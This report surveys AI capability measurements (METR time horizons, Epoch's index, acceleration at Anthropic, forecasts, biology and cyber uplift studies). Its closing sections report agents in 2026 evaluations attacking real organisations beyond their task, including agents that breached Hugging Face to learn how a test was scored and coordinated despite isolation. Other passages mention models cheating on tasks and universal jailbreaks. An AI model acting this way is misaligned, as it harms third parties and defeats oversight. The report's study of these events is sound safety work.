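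On the older version of METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For *P* to be 0.8, the exponent must be −ln 4, or about −1.39. The two horizons are about 3.42 doublings apart, so *β* is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. With this value of *β*, the formula gives the model's chance of success on tasks of other lengths.

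| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% (calculated) |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% (calculated) |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% (calculated) |

A company that needs 95% reliability could trust the model only with tasks of about two minutes. The model's 80% horizon was about the same as older models', so its record 50% horizon came mainly from better results on long tasks.

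If five attempts at a 24-hour task were independent, at least one would succeed about 81% of the time under pass@k. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that fails a task once often fails it again for the same reason.

### From minutes to days

METR revised its tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing some that were flawed. The first four values below come from that revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

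| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on the years included. METR originally estimated seven months, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months for models since 2024, but based on only six data points. The January revision gave 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later gave figures of about four months.

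Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. In the table, the doubling time fell from 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about 4.1 doublings in 23 months) to 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 (about 2.4 doublings in nine months).

A common way to express the trend is to ask when a model will manage a task that takes a person a month. Megan Kinniment of METR counts a working month as 167 hours, as 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, reports. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. Starting from March 2026, that would take:

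- about 10 months at 89 days per doubling, until January 2027
- 13 to 14 months at four months per doubling, until about May 2027
- about 23 months at 207 days per doubling, close to METR's original estimate, until February 2028

All three dates assume that Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours, but that was a lower limit, so the date on each trend could be earlier. The dates are also for a 50% success rate. If success fell as gradually with task length as it did for Opus 4.5, a model with a 167-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about 16 hours at 80%.

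### What the time horizon leaves out

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. This test therefore can't reliably measure the best models either. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 87 hours, over five times the lower limit that METR could measure. It did so by converting the model's gain over Opus 4.6 on a different capability measure into 2.86 doublings of the horizon. The conversion is speculative, since it assumes that the old relation between the two measures still holds. Anthropic's own tests offer some support for a long horizon, because Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

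A modest error in the horizon changes forecasts only slightly, far less than an error in the doubling time would. The March correction of up to 20% is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the fastest estimate. Even if the horizon were overstated by a factor of two, the predicted dates would move back by only one doubling time.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, it obtained three different horizons depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated (METR, *Updates*). Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluators discard those attempts. Its 50% horizon would be below 16 hours under the first method and above 16 hours under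 the other two. Counting cheating as failure seems right for measuring useful work, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a program must be able to grade the result. This difference may matter a lot. In METR's own study, software maintainers would have rejected about half the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. If people rejected half of a model's successes at every task length, its success rate would never reach 50%, and it would have no 50% horizon.

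Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, raises a deeper objection to the scale itself. He praises the care that went into METR's 107 original software problems but objects to measuring difficulty by human working time and to using 50% success as the standard. He calls it absurd to claim that AI would soon handle most messy hour-long cognitive tasks when models still failed at circling the letter *r* in "strawberry".

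The objection applies more to claims about work in general than to METR's measurements. AI success on METR's software tasks falls as the time a person needs for them rises, but it did not on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects. The time a person needs for a task may therefore predict an AI's success in programming but be almost no use for predicting it in animation.

According to its *Featured Research*, METR analysed nine benchmarks covering science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found rates of improvement generally similar to the original seven-month doubling. This makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to software. Even at similar rates, however, models' horizons could remain much shorter for years in fields where they started far behind.

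### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The method estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a smaller index of the same kind, built from mathematics questions. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

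*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a*ⱼ is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared through a third model that has taken both of their tests.

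Epoch AI scales its scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

An ECI point has no meaning outside the index. A 10-point gain does not mean a model is 10% more useful, and a gain from 150 to 160 may matter more or less in practice than one from 130 to 140. Flaws in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index, although combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one bad test.

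### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, the slowest being a straight line, which means constant progress, and the fastest a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

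A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early results and checked its prediction errors up to six months ahead, then added one more result and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to older kinds of model. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The comparison slightly favours this two-line fit, because the researchers already knew how important reasoning models had become when they included it. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the comparison is much better evidence that progress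 sped up than of how fast it is now.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for these conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to reveal a change.

The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both fields, so developers can train a model by letting it try millions of problems and rewarding correct solutions. Progress may have been slower in fields where answers are harder to check.

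Epoch AI's result concerns a change that began in 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked for another in 2026, partly by examining companies' revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total could speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew faster than before. For example, if one company's revenue grows from 90 to 270 to 810 and another's from 10 to 100 to 1,000, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold and then 4.9-fold, although each company's growth rate is constant. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun.

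### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR obtained much better evidence from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research, and it published its findings on 5 November. According to the report, as quoted by Zvi, the data METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic denied a few of METR's requests for data, according to The Indian Express.

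In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which ones relied on hidden evidence. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it other interests in what outsiders learn. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts access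 to the companies' models and free use of them.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

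The estimate includes three then-unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to these newer models.

Progress normally depends on computing power, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18, so using AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

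Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though the researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress in the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no evidence of significant ones. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

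According to the report's opening, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, the estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and because AECI has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness. The METR staff who worked on the project disagreed among themselves.

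The best public models show no comparable doubling. Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to its trend of 14 or 15 since 2024. Some of Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from a slow start, as the company caught up with its rivals. Zvi prefers another explanation, that the acceleration is clear only when models the public has not seen are included. Both explanations could be true. METR's investigation covered one company, so it cannot show whether OpenAI or Google sped up by the same amount.

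### What the companies report about their own research

Companies' figures on AI-assisted research measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so the number of discoveries may not have risen as much.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what the figure implies. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output is

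*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*)

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *β* is here the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code output rises eightfold, other work stays the same and *β* is one half, total output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

This model assumes that code can replace other work to a certain degree. If it cannot, extra code is worth less, and researchers should spend their time elsewhere. Kwa shows that changing this assumption hardly affects the rise in total output. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers would cut coding to 17% of their time, and AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. The time saved would still raise total output 2.75 times. If they are good substitutes, researchers would spend 95% of their time coding. AI would then need to make coding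 only 4.2 times as fast, and total output would rise 3.07 times.

The two effects nearly cancel by coincidence. To a first approximation, the correction for substitution is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, where *M* is the growth in code. This is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

The answer is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding, which Kwa set at one half because people he asked found that reasonable. The same model gives a gain of 1.9 times at 30% and 4.3 times at 70%. Code quality also matters. In METR's trial of software developers in early 2025, those allowed to use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines, though with a wide margin of error. If Anthropic's code were padded to the same extent, and AI helped less with important code than with routine code, the gain would be between 1.84 and 2.08 times. People may also write code they don't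 need because AI has made it easy. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

More productive researchers do not speed up the whole company by the same factor, because they share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research speed = (researcher productivity)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

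If researchers become 2.5 times as productive and compute stays the same, the speedup is about 1.66 times. That is close to the 1.6 implied by METR's figures, although Kwa's estimate is for the spring and METR's is for October. To double the speed, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

The same rule casts doubt on employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier. If that were right, research would be nearly four times as fast, above the top of METR's range. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

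Anthropic's own assessments of AI capabilities rose during 2026. Its February risk report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) objected in May that the survey was small and provided little evidence about the level of risk. In April Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic still did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast, but was less sure because its best tests had begun to saturate.

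These assessments may be consistent with METR's estimate of 1.9, which includes every cause of acceleration. If AI alone made research about 1.6 times as fast, Anthropic was right that the effect had not reached 2. But ETV Bharat reports that METR reviewed the August report, a private version of it and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In early November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

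According to The Indian Express, OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards its target of building an AI researcher by March 2028 that could advance both deep learning and alignment. Deep learning is the technique behind today's models, and alignment is the work of making models behave as intended. The target is a company's plan for a product, and nobody outside OpenAI has published an investigation like METR's to test it.

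### Forecasts that disagree

The earliest forecasts concern AI taking over AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes this happening during 2027. Zvi considers METR's findings several months ahead of that timeline. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

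He also quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. Anthropic's own models estimated that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is a weak basis for projecting another sixteen months, especially if Anthropic handed over the easiest work first.

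Kwa predicted a later date using a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. According to METR's *Notes*, he forecast in February 2026 that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. His forecast predates most of the evidence above. Its 99% threshold is also high, since a company whose AI systems did 90% of the work could already be progressing very fast.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), reports much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so forecasts without this assumption would be later.

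Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from differing definitions. The institute's definition of general intelligence requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI passes that level. If AI did so in AI research in 2028, accounting in 2030 and child psychotherapy in 2048, a forecast of 2028 for automated research and one of 2048 for general intelligence would both be correct.

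The definitions don't fully explain the gap between the dates. If automated researchers made progress many times faster, automating the remaining occupations would probably not take another twenty years. Anyone who accepts the early dates for AI research and the late ones for everything else has to believe that something slows progress in between, such as limited computing power or a shortage of data about work that computers cannot grade.

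Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2025, METR's trend implied that models would do month-long tasks by early 2030, as 張 reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would give about 3.6 hours in March 2026, but Mythos Preview had at least 16. Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either, according to Zvi. Recent benchmark results also suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

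Most of these misses concern programming, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, so they are a good reason to expect further surprises in those areas. They are weaker evidence about the institute's forecast for general intelligence, which depends on many kinds of work that neither METR's tasks nor Epoch AI's index covers.

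## Expert-level skill in biology and cyber security

Policymakers worry most about faster progress in biology and cyber security, where misuse can do great harm. A contagious virus can spread far beyond its release site, and one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations at once. Researchers can also test for much of the relevant skill, which is harder for other dangers, such as a model that helps a government suppress dissent. Decisions about whether to release a model therefore depend heavily on its test results in these two fields.

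The scarcity of expert skill has always given some protection against mass-casualty attacks. Suppose one person in a million wants to carry out such an attack and 10,000 people have the skill to do it. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gave ten million people the same skill, the expected number would be 10. This calculation leaves out materials, money and the police, but it shows why researchers study whether AI can raise beginners to expert level.

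### Knowledge, practical skill and uplift

A man who has never worked in a laboratory may still fail to grow human cells, even with a device that gives a perfect written answer to any question he asks about it. He might not ask about contamination because he has never heard of it. The device can describe what healthy cells look like, but he has to decide whether his own match the description. He also has to handle tiny amounts of liquid without spilling or spoiling them, which takes practice.

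The device gives him knowledge, the ability to state what to do, as distinct from practical skill, the ability to do it. Uplift is the difference the device makes to his results, so it would give him none if a free textbook contained the same answers.

Uplift also depends on who has the device. Suppose success requires a correct plan and correct execution. Using only the internet, the novice has a 40% chance of making a correct plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, so he succeeds 2% of the time. Perfect answers raise his chance of a correct plan to 100%, so he succeeds 5% of the time. A trained technician with the same chance of making a correct plan, but a 60% chance of carrying it out, would go from 24% to 60%. The device multiplies both people's chances by 2.5, but it adds 3 percentage points for the novice and 36 for the technician.

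The gap between knowledge and practical skill is much smaller in cyber security than in biology. An AI agent with access to a computer can run commands, see the results and try again, so no person has to learn hands-on skills.

### What models know about biology and chemistry

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, covers laboratory methods and the diagnosis of failed experiments. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

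The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, reports that expert virologists scored 21.1% on the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't require images. A model that scored 40% would nearly double the experts' score but still get most questions wrong. A virologist might notice when the model's advice was bad, but a beginner probably would not. The questions also exclude explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack.

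The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher in relative terms, which puts the best biology score at about 61% (38 × 1.6). AISI described chemistry as catching up quickly.

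Models did even better at working out why an experiment had failed. Experts scored 44% on biology questions of this kind, and the most advanced systems scored about 83%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts for the first time on questions with images, such as photographs of bacteria in a dish. AI models grade the troubleshooting answers, and AISI is still working on ways to validate these graders. AISI also cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match a PhD researcher's help in a laboratory.

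Beginners can use some of this knowledge. In an AISI study, non-experts wrote step-by-step instructions for a procedure with viruses. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate in the AI group would be about 54%.

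*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) also found that novices with a language model were roughly four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without one. Like AISI's protocol study, this measured work that people can do at a desk.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on whether AI models help novices do biology work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.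 The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical.

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

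Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the people who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones.

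Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may have raised that chance by half or had no effect, but they probably did not triple it.

The participants' experience helps explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to finished work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As a result, participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but requested the correct ones at a similar rate to participants without it. AISI had likewise found that models could retrieve the parts of a DNA design but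 struggled to put them in the right order.

About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they never used the models' ability to interpret photographs, a skill in which models had just overtaken experts. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, and the belief that AI would have helped grew stronger among those without it.

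The trial also tested older models. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. Models have improved greatly since then, and people have had more practice with them, so a repeat of the trial today could find much larger uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

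A real attacker using the same models would face different conditions from the participants. The researchers made success easier by supplying a fully equipped laboratory, simplifying some of the work and not requiring anyone to join the separate tasks into one project. But participants had only 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home or ask another person for help. The trial also excluded trained biologists, who may gain more from good answers because they already have the skills to act on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the trial's design.

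AISI has also run laboratory studies, and its brief account of them sounds more worrying. It reports that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI does not give the success rates or report how people without AI did. Motivation may explain the link between use and success, since keen participants probably asked more questions and worked harder. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

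| Task | Result with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering biology questions (model alone) | about 61% | 38% for PhD-level experts |
| Diagnosing failed biology experiments (model alone) | about 83% | 44% for experts |
| Writing a feasible protocol (novices) | 4.7 times the odds | novices with only the internet |
| Completing three core laboratory tasks (novices) | 5.2% | 6.6% for novices with only the internet |

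The advantage from AI shrinks as tasks get closer to hands-on laboratory work. These studies used different people, models and tasks, so their results cannot show exactly how much it shrinks at each stage.

### From apprentice to expert in cyber security

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by how much experience a person would need to complete them. The lowest level is for technical people who are not security specialists. Apprentice tasks need less than a year of experience, practitioner tasks need more, and expert tasks typically need over ten years. In many of the tasks, the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

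In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice cybersecurity tasks, but two years later the best models succeeded half the time. No model completed an expert task until April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

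"Expert-level" here describes the tasks, not the scores of a group of experts. A security specialist with ten years' experience might fail many of these tasks, especially ones outside their specialty. A model that solves 73% of them may therefore outperform nearly all specialists, but the score alone doesn't establish that it outperforms most of them.

AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, which multiplies it by 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by 5.9 a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

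AISI could not tell whether those two models marked the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had also timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

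### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack on a company involves a long series of steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to complete the whole series. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

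GPT-5.5 soon finished the attack too, succeeding in two of ten attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and AISI later put the figure at three. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six. With ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no model had solved before.

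In such long tasks, a small gain in reliability at each step can raise the chance of finishing so much that it looks like a sudden new ability. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish the whole attack three times in ten, while one with a 98.4% chance would finish six times in ten.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. It had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An attacker could keep trying after a failure, but at a real company the first failed attempt might alert the security team.

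AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then worked on harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the simulation had taken five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

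GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Few organisations could hire a skilled security specialist for two days at either price, so the cost of such an attack may matter as much as its difficulty.

AISI lists several limits to the result. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI had intended. The network had automatic protection but no people watching for intruders, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' systems. But AISI also expects that better harnesses, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results, and it regards its findings as a minimum estimate of their ability.

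Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own.

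AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Safeguards only partly prevent the public from using these abilities. By late 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it had tested. Finding one was becoming harder, at least for requests about biological misuse. It took an expert ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. Safeguards offer little protection on open-weight models, which Haigh expects to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

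None of these tests measures uplift, because the models worked alone. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of uplift, commissioned by AISI, in which 157 people with limited skill attempted cyber security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Like the laboratory trial, it ended before the most capable models arrived. Uplift may also matter less in cyber security than in biology, since someone who can hand the whole attack to an AI agent needs little skill of their own.

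### AI agents that attacked real targets

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test went beyond their simulations and acted against real targets. In one incident, AISI had given agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring the agents in real time.

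In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

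Benchmarks had not revealed this danger because they measure whether a model succeeds against a target it is given. A score of 73% on expert tasks does not show whether the model will leave other computers alone. The incidents showed that agents could act together against a target nobody had assigned, and that their skills worked on live systems as well as simulated ones. Limits on public release would not have prevented the incidents, because they happened during testing.

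The incidents are good evidence that agents can behave this way, but they do not show how likely it is in ordinary use. There were only a few bad runs, and the agents already had instructions to attack something, so nobody can infer from them what a model would do while preparing a company's accounts.

### How far the evidence reaches in each field

The evidence linking test scores to real effects is much stronger in cyber security than in biology. A model that breaks into a simulated network has carried out an attack, using many of the same kinds of software that real companies use, whereas a model that answers a virology question has only described something. The incidents of 2026 confirmed that models can also use these abilities outside tests.

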